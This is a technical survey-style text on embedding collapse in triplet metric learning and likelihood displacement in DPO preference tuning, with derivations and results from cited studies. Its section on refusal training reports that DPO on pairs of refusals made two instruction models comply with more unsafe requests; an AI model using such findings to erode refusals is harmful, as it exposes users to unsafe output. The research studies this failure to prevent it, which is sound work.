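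The nearest triplet-separated arrangement may be a collapsed one, because if all points coincide, every distance is zero and the definition holds trivially. A few points with many dimensions to move in can probably be sorted into classes with small moves, but when many points share few dimensions, bunching them together can take less movement than sorting them. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with 20 random points in a plane, for which the nearest triplet-separated arrangement squeezes the points into a small area.

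The idea is reasonable but has little support. The link to batch size is a hypothesis based on the toy example and the two earlier papers, with no new training runs to test it. The proof also sets the margin to zero, which is the only case where a collapsed embedding counts as perfect. With a margin of 0.2, it has a loss of 0.2 on every triplet. The guarantee also weakens as a model approaches collapse, where it would be most useful, because one of the constants depends on how widely the points spread in every direction.

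The stuck runs of Hermans and colleagues also count against the hypothesis. They used batches of about 126 photos and 128 dimensions, so by this rule they should not have gotten stuck. The rule might still hold if it depends on the size of the pool the triplets are drawn from rather than the batch size.

### Why the closest negatives can move closer

Xuan and colleagues studied how a single update affects a triplet. They plot each triplet with the anchor's similarity to the positive, $S_{ap}$, on the horizontal axis and its similarity to the negative, $S_{an}$, on the vertical axis. Triplets below the diagonal are ordered correctly, and those above it are called hard triplets. Collapsed triplets lie in the top right corner, where both similarities equal 1.

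They use the logistic triplet loss on vectors of length one. Let $\eta$ be the step size, which is the learning rate times the weight $\sigma(S_{an} - S_{ap})$. One step of gradient descent gives

$$f_p' = f_p + \eta f_a, \qquad f_n' = f_n - \eta f_a, \qquad f_a' = f_a + \eta f_p - \eta f_n$$

where $f_a$, $f_p$ and $f_n$ are the three vectors. Multiplying these out, with $S_{pn}$ for the similarity between positive and negative, gives the new dot products:

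$$S_{ap}' = (1 + \eta^2) S_{ap} + 2\eta - \eta S_{pn} - \eta^2 S_{an}$$

$$S_{an}' = (1 + \eta^2) S_{an} - 2\eta + \eta S_{pn} - \eta^2 S_{ap}$$

Suppose the positive is a wren in an unusual pose, with $S_{ap} = 0.5$, and the negative is a sparrow on the same kind of branch as the anchor, with $S_{an} = 0.95$. Let $S_{pn} = 0.475$ and $\eta = 0.06$ (a learning rate of about 0.1). The anchor's dot product with the positive rises by 0.09 and its dot product with the negative falls by 0.09, as intended.

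But the vectors no longer have length one: the anchor's length is 0.975, the positive's 1.031 and the negative's 0.943. Cosine similarity divides by these lengths, which cancels about 84% of the negative's move but only 3% of the positive's. The negative already points in almost the same direction as the anchor, so subtracting a bit of the anchor mostly shortens it and barely turns it. In this example, each similarity changes by roughly $2\eta(1 - S^2)$, and $1 - S^2$ is 0.75 for the positive and 0.0975 for the negative.

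The other problem is that training cannot move the vectors directly. It changes the model's parameters, which all photos share, and a change that moves the anchor towards the positive is likely to drag along a negative that looks almost the same to the model. Xuan and colleagues call this entanglement and model it with an extra term:

$$\Delta S_{an}^{\text{total}} = \Delta S_{an} + p\, S_{ap} S_{an}\, \Delta S_{ap}$$

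and the same with the two similarities swapped. The constant $p$ sets the strength of the coupling, from 0 for none to 1 for full coupling.

| Stage | $S_{ap}$ | $S_{an}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.500 | 0.950 |
| After the step, before renormalising | 0.590 | 0.860 |
| After renormalising (changes of +0.087 and −0.014) | 0.587 | 0.936 |
| With full coupling, $p = 1$ | 0.580 | 0.977 |

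With full coupling, the sparrow ends up closer to the anchor by 0.027. Any $p$ above about 0.35 reverses its direction. The loss still falls, from 0.94 to 0.91, because the positive has gained more similarity to the anchor than the negative has. Repeated steps like this move the triplet to the top right corner, where the loss is 0.69.

The coupling term is a guess at how a network behaves. Xuan and colleagues chose its form for simplicity and did not derive $p$ from a real network. But when they followed the hard triplets of a batch over the first 12 training iterations, most moved towards the corner as predicted. The same calculation for the margin-based loss gave similar results.

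### Dropping the pull on the positive

If the pull towards the positive drags the negative along, one remedy is to remove that pull for hard triplets, those with $S_{an} > S_{ap}$. Xuan and colleagues replace the loss on these triplets with $\lambda S_{an}$, setting $\lambda$ to 1, so that it only pushes the anchor and the negative apart. They keep the ordinary loss for all other triplets.

In the example, a step of the same size lowers $S_{an}$ from 0.950 to 0.937 and leaves $S_{ap}$ almost unchanged; with full coupling, $S_{ap}$ falls slightly, to 0.494. Because the step does not pull the positive toward the anchor, the negative is not drawn in with it. The ordinary step would reduce the ordinary loss more, narrowing the difference between the similarities from 0.45 to 0.40, compared with 0.44 here, but it does so by moving both similarities toward 1.

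The next table shows recall at 1, the percentage of searches in which the top result is correct. It compares the results with those from training with semi-hard negatives on the same type of network.

| Dataset | Semi-hard negatives | Hard negatives with the modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels-50K (hotels) | 18.78 | 29.24 |
| CAR (car models) | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| CUB (bird species) | 56.7 | 57.7 |
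| Stanford Online Products | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| In-shop (clothes) | 90.6 | 90.9 |

The gain from the modified loss is large for hotels and small almost everywhere else. Xuan and colleagues connect this to the share of triplets that are still hard once training stabilises, which is large for hotels and very small for clothes. The modified loss also leaves looser clusters in the training data. Xuan and colleagues think looser clusters help with new classes, because a model that forces very different photos of one class together is largely memorising that class.

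Xu and colleagues object that this account doesn't explain why hard negatives often work. Xuan and colleagues have a partial answer. They found that ordinary training on hard negatives collapsed on the bird, car and hotel datasets, where early batches contained many hard triplets. But their settings also fit the rival account, because the reported models used a batch size twice the embedding dimension on those three datasets and equal to it on the product and clothing datasets. Twice is hardly the "much greater" batch size that the rival account describes, but these results still don't separate the two explanations.

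Xuan and colleagues remove support from the positive, which is the opposite of what seems to help in preference tuning, where MIO and InfoPO add support for the preferred response. Both approaches make sense if the unintended effect falls on a different item in each setting. In a hard triplet, pulling the positive toward the anchor also pulls the negative closer. In DPO, gradient entanglement means that lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one.

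### Do the hidden states of language models collapse?

A language model also turns its input into vectors, called hidden states, and the final layer's hidden state at each position determines the probabilities of the next token. If these vectors collapsed as embeddings do, the model would give nearly the same next-token probabilities after every prompt. No one appears to have published a measurement of such a collapse in a preference-tuned model, or of its equivalent in a trained reward model.

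The most direct evidence points the other way. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions the hidden states of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, make use of. Their measure is the effective rank

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 100 if it is spread evenly over 100. It rose steadily during SFT and again during DPO. Li, Agrawal and colleagues compare the rise under DPO to contrastive learning on images, which also tends to increase the rank. So the analogy with metric learning may hold here for its success and not for its failure.

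This evidence comes from only one model. RankMe also uses only shares of variance, so it would not detect a collapse in which all the hidden states shrank towards their average by the same factor. But the output of such a model would hardly depend on its prompts, and somebody would have noticed.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support. The study tracked the internal activity that accompanies two faults, repetition and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). SFT substantially changed the geometry of this activity, while reward-based training largely preserved that geometry and changed how the model used it. The paper suggests that DPO may also often preserve more of the structure than SFT does, which is hard to reconcile with a wholesale collapse.

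In preference-tuned language models, the closest analogue to embedding collapse is a shift shared by all hidden states. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to rank responses by their average log-probability per token, without a reference model. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model ranked the best of four responses first in 99.5% of unseen cases, but almost all its text degenerated into repetitions of a single meaningless token, "textt". Fourteen of 17 base models broke down in this way, repeating either one token or the forms of one word.

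Li, Javanmardi and colleagues traced this to a vector that training adds to the final hidden states at every position, in both preferred and rejected responses. In four of the failed runs, the vector lowered the log-probabilities of both by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the difference between them by less than 3 on average. The ranking loss depends only on this difference, so it did little to stop the shift. Adding the vector to an untrained copy of the model also caused the repetition, while adding random vectors of the same length did not.

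The cause resembles the one in metric learning, since in both cases the loss does not account for a change that affects both items, but the geometry differs. Adding the same vector to every hidden state preserves the distances between them, whereas collapse shrinks those distances to almost nothing. Cosine similarity can be misleading here, because a large shared vector makes all the hidden states point in similar directions without bringing them closer together.

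Ordinary DPO also produced a shared shift, but it did not break down, even with three times the usual training. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues attribute this to how early its loss saturates. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so at $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 tokens, an average difference of 0.3 per token already reduces the weight to 0.05. SimPO, a relative of DPO that averages over tokens, did break down on two Llama models with the longer training. SFT alone also produced a shared shift, though it did not push any token to the top, so a shared shift does not require a contrastive loss.

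*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one from losing information when the model maps distinguishable responses to the same point, and one from fitting a single score to preferences that may be inconsistent. If every response had the same embedding, the model would predict each preference with probability one half, for a loss of 0.69 per pair. A collapsed embedding model has the same loss under the logistic triplet loss. This analysis is theoretical and is not evidence that trained reward models collapse.

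### Less varied output is a different problem

People also say a tuned model has collapsed when it keeps giving similar answers. This can happen without its hidden states collapsing, because a model can have well-separated hidden states for different prompts and still answer each prompt in only one way.

The objective behind DPO reduces variety somewhat, even if training goes perfectly. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.3, the ideal solution at $\beta = 0.1$ makes the better one 20 times as likely as the other.

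Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, propose another cause, neuron collapse, which occurs in the model's weights rather than its hidden states. They scale each column of a weight matrix to length one, then sum the reciprocals of the distances between all pairs of columns, so the sum rises when the columns crowd together. In the first two layers, the sum fell under SFT and rose under DPO, with a larger rise for smaller $\beta$. Yang, Jia and colleagues attribute long, repetitive answers to this crowding.

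One method tries to prevent this by rotating all the weight vectors of a layer together, which keeps the angles between them fixed. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate was 11.4% with this method and 9.7% with DPO, and its answers were about a quarter shorter than with DPO. But the method also trains only 0.015% of the parameters, so the improvement may come partly from changing the model less.

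Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's output. After DPO, Tülu 3.1 was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program can check. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that this stage made the model more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem within 16 attempts, but less likely within 256. The effective rank of the hidden states, which had risen during DPO, fell during this stage.

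## Why preferred and rejected responses lose probability together

The DPO loss allows likelihood displacement because it constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. This does not explain why both responses lose probability so often, when the preferred one could rise while the rejected one falls. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, looked for an explanation in the gradients of the two responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, traced the effect to the model's internal vectors and found that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning.

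### One update to a preference pair

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Each points in the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises that log-probability fastest. A DPO update on the pair moves the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the pair's current weight. A small move changes a log-probability by roughly the inner product of the move and the gradient, so

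$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\left(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\right)$$

The change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap between the log-probabilities grows by $C\lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2$. This can't be negative, so the loss falls regardless of how each log-probability changes. Whether each one rises or falls depends on the size of $g_w \cdot g_l$. The last column gives the changes in units of $C$.

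| Size of $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Preferred | Rejected | Example: $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$, $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls | 1, 4, 0.5 | +0.5 and −3.5 |
| Above $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls | 1, 4, 1.5 | −0.5 and −2.5 |
| Above $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ | Rises | Rises | 4, 1, 1.5 | +2.5 and +0.5 |

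If the squared norms are 1 and 4 and the inner product is 1.5, the preferred response loses 0.5 and the rejected one loses 2.5. The gap between them still grows by 2, so the loss falls.

The inner product of the two gradients is the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle between them, so the preferred response loses probability when that cosine exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert / \lVert g_l \rVert$. In the example, the cosine is 0.75 and the ratio is 0.5. If the gradients had equal norms, the cosine would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. A pair's own update therefore lowers the probability of its preferred response only if the rejected response has the longer gradient and the two gradients point in similar enough directions.

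Yuan and colleagues often found that it did. One likely reason is that the gradient of a token's log-probability is near zero when the model is almost certain of the token, and much larger when the token is improbable. Pushing the rejected response down should then make its gradient larger, so that both responses become more likely to lose probability together as training goes on. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run that fits this, in which the preferred response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout.

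DPO gives the two gradients equal weight, but other losses do not. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the update as $d_w g_w - d_l g_l$ and ask which weights $d_w$ and $d_l$ keep the preferred response's probability from falling and the rejected response's from rising. In the example, the ratio $d_w / d_l$ would have to lie between 1.5 and 2.67, a range they call the disentanglement band. DPO's ratio is always 1, so it falls outside the band.

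The direction also depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues ran DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, and tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries on evaluation data. Both tended to rise with Mistral 7B, especially late in training, and both fell with Llama-3 8B. In each run the two curves rose and fell together while the gap between them widened. The data and settings were the same, so the similarity of the summaries can't alone determine the direction. However, in a comparison of nine losses, also on Mistral 7B, they describe both log-probabilities as tending to fall under DPO, which is not quite consistent with the rise they report here. A joint rise can also do harm, because if the rejected response contains dangerous instructions, training has made the model more likely to write them.

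### Why similar responses have similar gradients

Suppose a model must label a tweet's sentiment. The preferred response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the rejected one replaces "Positive" with "Negative". At the first word, DPO raises the probability of "Positive" and lowers that of "Negative" in the same context, as intended. The remaining words occur in both responses, so DPO raises their probability after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". These two contexts and their gradients are nearly the same, so the increases and decreases mostly cancel.

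Yuan and colleagues show in a simplified model that the net effect on shared words is to lower their probability. They assume that each shared word is at least as probable in the preferred response as in the rejected one. The gradient is larger where the word is less probable, so the push to lower it in the rejected response outweighs the push to raise it in the preferred one. If a shared word has probability 0.6 after "Positive" and 0.4 after "Negative", with a single alternative taking the rest, then by their formula a step of size one lowers its log-probability in the preferred response by 0.16. The log-probability of "Positive" itself rises by 1 if the two labels start out equally likely, so seven such shared words are enough to make the preferred response less probable overall.

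This was tested by training GPT-2 small on labelled tweets. The preferred response gained probability when it consisted of the label alone. It lost probability when the word "sentiment" followed the label, and lost more when the label was followed by a longer ending. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative cosine similarity, while the gradients for some of the words shared by both responses had a similarity close to 1.

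In the runs with endings, the preferred response lost probability even though the inner product never grew large enough to predict a fall. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose. Updates on other tweets may also have contributed, because the condition covers only the effect of a pair's own update. All the responses use the same wording, and the preferred and rejected labels are swapped for negative tweets, so every update also changes the probabilities of the responses to other tweets.

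Measurements on a general-purpose dataset also suggest that entanglement within a pair is common but often moderate. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed the inner products for UltraFeedback test pairs with Llama 3-8B after SFT and found that 71.4% were positive. For 81.7% of pairs, the inner product was smaller than the squared norm of the rejected response's gradient, so an update on that pair alone would lower the rejected response's probability, as intended. On average, the inner product was less than a fifth of that squared norm. These figures don't include the norm of the preferred response's gradient, which is needed to determine how often the preferred response's probability would fall.

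Yang, Jiang and colleagues also picked out some strange pairs from UltraFeedback, including one in which both responses are "Female." That pair is harmless, because identical responses have identical gradients and the update is zero. Near-duplicates can do damage, such as another of their pairs, in which both responses are sentences about Dan getting a coke out of the cooler and differ mainly in whether they identify him as the protagonist.

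### Preferring No to Never

Displacement can occur even when the two responses share no words. Razin and colleagues produced it by training on a single prompt with one-token responses. Their explanation starts with the model's last layer, which holds an output vector $u_z$ for each token $z$ in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of each output vector with the current hidden state $h$ to get that token's score, then turns the scores into probabilities.

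To keep the mathematics manageable, Razin and colleagues treat $h$ and the output vectors as numbers that training can change directly, and ignore the network that computes $h$. For a preferred token $w$ and a rejected token $l$, their theorem then comes to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_w = c\left[(u_w - \bar u)\cdot(u_w - u_l) + (1 - \pi_w + \pi_l)\,\lVert h \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $t$ is training time, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the two tokens, $c$ is a positive factor that depends on the loss, and $\bar u$ is the average of all output vectors, weighted by each token's probability.

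The term with $\lVert h \rVert^2$ comes from changes to the output vectors and is never negative. The other term comes from the hidden state, which training moves in the direction $u_w - u_l$. Any token whose output vector points that way gains score, including tokens that are in neither response. If the likely ones among them gain more than the preferred token does, it can lose probability. Multiplying out the product gives two quantities that make a fall more severe:

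- $u_w \cdot u_l$, which is large when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar output vectors.
- The sum of $\pi_z\, u_z \cdot (u_w - u_l)$ over all other tokens $z$, which is large when likely tokens point in the direction of the update.

A made-up vocabulary of three tokens shows how this can favour the wrong answer. The first number in each output vector represents agreement, and the second represents how natural the word is as a reply to a yes-or-no question. The training pair has No as the preferred response and Never as the rejected one, so the hidden state moves in the direction $(-2, 2) - (-3, -2) = (1, 4)$. The last column shows the probabilities after one update with $C = 0.01$.

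| Token | Output vector | Product with (1, 4) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 2) | 6 | 70% | 69.6% |
| Yes | (2, 2) | 10 | 28% | 28.7% |
| Never | (−3, −2) | −11 | 2% | 1.6% |

No and Never both express disagreement, so most of it cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. The difference is mainly in the second number, which is as large for Yes as for No. In real models, too, Razin and colleagues found that $u_w - u_l$ is mostly at right angles to $u_w$, the preferred token's vector. For No and Never in Gemma-2B, the part along $u_w$ had length 0.16 and the part at right angles to it had length 3.14.

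If $h$ stays fixed and only the output vectors change, the first term of the theorem disappears and the preferred token can't lose probability. Yuan and colleagues also froze the hidden states in their analysis of single tokens, and found that the preferred token's probability rises. Razin and colleagues use the fixed-$h$ result against Ren and Sutherland, who proposed the squeezing effect as the cause of displacement but analysed it with a fixed hidden state.

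### The one-prompt experiments

Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model would say a given statement, with answers such as Yes, No, Sure and Never. After SFT on such answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of answers. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell on average, and which tokens with a different meaning gained probability.

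| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall in the preferred token | Gains for a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

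Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse. When the preferred response's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, the displacement was benign because the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as the lower-case form. Displacement is catastrophic when training a model to prefer "No" makes "Yes" more likely.

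These numbers are the largest falls between any two steps of a run, not necessarily falls from start to finish, so they look worse than they are. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No to Never, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 at step 5. But by step 25, lower-case "no" had gained 0.90 and Yes was no longer among the biggest gainers. After 100 steps, Gemma-2B's probability of No was on average 0.84 higher than at the start. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so by their definition Gemma-2B's No was not displaced. The experiment does show that a model can pass through a phase of giving the opposite answer while its loss falls at every step. This matters in practice because developers rarely train until the probabilities have settled.

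Displacement can be benign in more ways when responses are longer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update also raised the probability of reworded versions of the preferred response, while unrelated responses hardly changed. The paper suggests that this "semantic spillover" may explain displacement. If the probability moves to paraphrases, users lose nothing. In mathematics, however, only a few answers are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic. Razin and colleagues attribute DPO's known tendency to lower scores on reasoning benchmarks to this.

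It is also not obvious that the preferred response's probability should rise. Yuan and colleagues point out that in the original form of RLHF, both responses come from models that are still in training, so the preferred one may be mediocre. They worry about a fall in its probability mainly when it comes from a stronger model or a human expert. Chen, Wu and colleagues also concede that preserving the preferred response is "not universally optimal".

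### The CHES score

To find the pairs that cause displacement in a real dataset, Razin and colleagues extended their theorem to responses of many tokens. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

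To first order, the preferred response loses probability when $g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_w \rVert^2$ is positive. CHES is the same expression with summed hidden states in place of gradients. Hidden states can replace gradients here because a response's gradient with respect to the output vectors is a sum over its tokens, in which each hidden state is multiplied by the model's prediction error at that position. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore a weighted sum of products between hidden states, with weights from −2 to 2. Razin and colleagues set all the weights to 1, a crude simplification that they justify by noting that over 69% of the weights were positive on average. With this simplification, computing the score takes only one pass of the model over the dataset and no gradients.

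They tested the CHES score on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from the bottom, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the top, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. Without exception, the higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the lowest groups they gained probability. Two other measures of similarity failed to predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the two final hidden states. The CHES ranking also predicted displacement on another dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO in place of DPO.

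Part of this success may come from length. The inner products between hidden states are nearly always positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response raises the score. Suppose all hidden states were the same vector of length one. A preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would have a score of 100 × 200 − 100², or 10,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −20,000. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, but they did not include the difference in length as a separate predictor in their comparison. To filter data, they switched to a version that uses the average hidden state of each response instead of the sum, which would give zero in both cases.

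### Training to refuse

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. They took about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench for training and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties.

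After one pass over the data, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. The training had no other goal that could have competed with refusing.

The problem was that both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring No to Never. Refusals as a whole became less likely, and the models complied more often instead. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, refusal rates dropped in both cases.

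Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, most of which contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer, raised refusal rates instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the rates more. A different set of pairs, each with a human-labelled refusal and a human-labelled compliant answer from various models, caused no displacement either.

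The filtering result may partly reflect shorter training. Five percent of the 370 pairs is about 18. With batches of 32 and a single pass, as in the other runs, that is one update, compared with about a dozen on the full dataset. Fewer updates would leave less room for displacement whichever pairs were kept, and the comparison does not include a run on a random 5%. But less training alone would not explain why refusals went up. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and beyond that refusal rates fell again.

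Learning rates may also have contributed to the damage, since smaller updates might have done less. For each dataset, Razin and colleagues chose the highest rate at which training remained stable, which was five times higher for the models' own responses than for the human-labelled ones. They do not claim that such damage is universal, and they note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, where displacement may be mostly benign.

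*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) objects to discarding so much data because a pair of similar responses may still carry useful local information, even if a loss based on their difference is the wrong way to extract it.

### Explanations that do not need a similar pair

A pair can also lose probability because of other pairs in the dataset. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token responses. It can happen when one prompt's preferred token is another prompt's rejected token, but it can also happen when the pairs share no tokens. For example, No may be preferred to Never in one pair, and Yes to Maybe in a pair for another prompt. If Yes is more likely than Maybe as an answer to the first prompt, training on the second pair tends to lower the probability of No for the first prompt, because hidden states for different prompts tend to have positive inner products.

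The DPO loss also does not increase when both responses in a pair lose probability by the same factor. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the term that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels from the reward gap, much as $Z(x)$ does in the derivation of DPO. If other responses gain enough to increase this term tenfold, and nothing else about the pair changes, both responses in the pair become ten times less likely but the loss stays the same.

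The usual derivation of DPO starts from an objective that penalises changes from the reference model over all possible responses. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that an objective that penalises changes only on the responses in the dataset leads to the same loss. In the best solutions to this second objective, every response in the dataset, preferred or rejected, has at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability, as long as some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high. This condition is likely to hold when the dataset has only two responses per prompt.

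If a response's probability changes by a factor $t$, its contribution to the KL penalty is its reference probability times $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$. Across all responses, lowering some probabilities raises others, and the total penalty can't drop below zero. But when the penalty covers only responses in the dataset, probability can move to other responses without increasing the penalty.

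Pipano and colleagues' account of displacement therefore applies to any pair, however different its responses are. But it describes a possible endpoint of training, and gradient descent from the reference model may not reach it. It doesn't explain why low-scoring pairs in the CHES experiment gained probability, or why both responses gained probability with Mistral 7B. Gradient entanglement better predicts which pairs lose probability. The penalty argument shows that both responses can lose probability even when the model fits the preference data perfectly.

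### Embedding collapse goes the other way

The first-order calculation also applies to the logistic triplet loss. Replacing the two log-probabilities with the anchor's similarities to the positive and the negative gives the same three cases. Entanglement between similar items therefore occurs in both fields, and the coupling term that Xuan and colleagues added to their model of hard triplets corresponds to $g_w \cdot g_l$.

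However, the two settings differ in which gradient is longer. In a hard triplet, the negative has the shorter gradient because its similarity is close to 1 and, as the earlier example showed, barely responds to changes in the vectors. If the gradients with respect to the network's parameters keep that order, a modest inner product between them is enough to raise both similarities. In preference tuning, the rejected response usually has the longer gradient, so a large inner product lowers both log-probabilities.

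Collapse and likelihood displacement also end differently. A collapsed embedding model can no longer distinguish positives from negatives, and its loss stays near 0.69. In likelihood displacement, the model separates the preferred response from the rejected one by a growing margin, and the loss can approach zero. But the model increasingly writes text that matches neither response. The loss and the reward gap don't reveal this, so a developer has to track the preferred response's own log-probability.

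The joint fall in probabilities and collapse are different failures, although the inheritance view is right that shared parameters contribute to both. The joint rise that Yuan and colleagues saw with Mistral 7B is closer to collapse, because it requires the same ordering of gradient lengths as the drift of a hard triplet. It can't go nearly as far, though, because the probabilities of the two responses can't add up to more than 100%.

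## What easy negatives do in each setting

Collapse and likelihood displacement are worst when the model represents two items similarly. An easy negative, by contrast, is one the model already separates from the positive. In metric learning, training on it neither improves nor harms the model. Its counterpart in preference tuning is a rejected response that the model is already very unlikely to generate, and lowering that response's probability further can still change the model considerably.

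### The active ratio

Once a negative is further from the anchor than the positive by more than the margin, the triplet's loss and gradient are both zero. After some training this is true of most random triplets, because most bird species don't look much alike. These triplets still take up computation, and they weaken the update if the loss is averaged over the batch. If only 5 of 100 triplets have a nonzero loss, the average gradient is a twentieth of what those 5 would give alone. The harm can be large, as Hermans and colleagues showed when they got poor results with random triplets.

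The active ratio is the share of a batch's samples that have nonzero loss. Zeng (2025), in *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, measured it on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes).

| Measure | Contrastive loss | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|
| Active ratio | 65% | 38% |
| Average gradient norm | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Epochs until the loss had fallen by 90% | 27 | 43 |

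Zeng concludes that the contrastive loss produces many small updates, while the triplet loss produces fewer, larger ones concentrated on difficult examples. The table gives values for epoch 100, but the training description mentions only 50 epochs.

By the formula, the contrastive loss keeps pushing on pairs that already satisfy the margin only if they are positive, because positive pairs add to the loss until their distance is zero. Zeng's explanation for the higher ratio wrongly extends this to all pairs. Half of the sampled pairs were positive. If all of those were still active, they account for 50 of the 65 percentage points, which means only 30% of the negative pairs were active. Easy negatives would then be at least as common under the contrastive loss as solved triplets are under the triplet loss.

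*Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to seven losses and five image datasets. A ratio based on nonzero loss doesn't suit all seven, because losses such as InfoNCE approach zero without reaching it. The paper counts a sample as active under InfoNCE if it violates an inequality between distances, and under a loss built on class centres if it lies closer to another class's centre than to its own. Comparisons across losses are rough because the criterion differs between them.

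In the later results, the active ratio is about 65% for contrastive-style losses and 38% for the triplet loss with the hardest negatives in the batch, and the gradient norms are 0.12 and 0.27 respectively. All four numbers match the earlier ones exactly, even though the network, the datasets and the method of choosing triplets had changed and the batch size had grown from 64 to 512, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

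A low active ratio doesn't guarantee better retrieval either. In Zeng's tests on bird photos, the top result was the right species in 34.2% of searches with the triplet loss and 31.5% with the contrastive loss. In the later comparison, the contrastive loss did better, at 51.4% to the triplet loss's 46.4%.

### When a preference pair saturates

The logistic function in DPO never reaches zero, so every preference pair is active in the strict sense, but the weight $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ falls from 0.5 at a reward gap of 0 to 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. A pair with a gap of 5 is roughly equivalent to a solved triplet.

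Unlike the gap in metric learning, the reward gap is zero when training starts, however easy the pair is. It equals $\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, where $\Delta_\theta$ is the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's in the model being trained, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference in the reference model.

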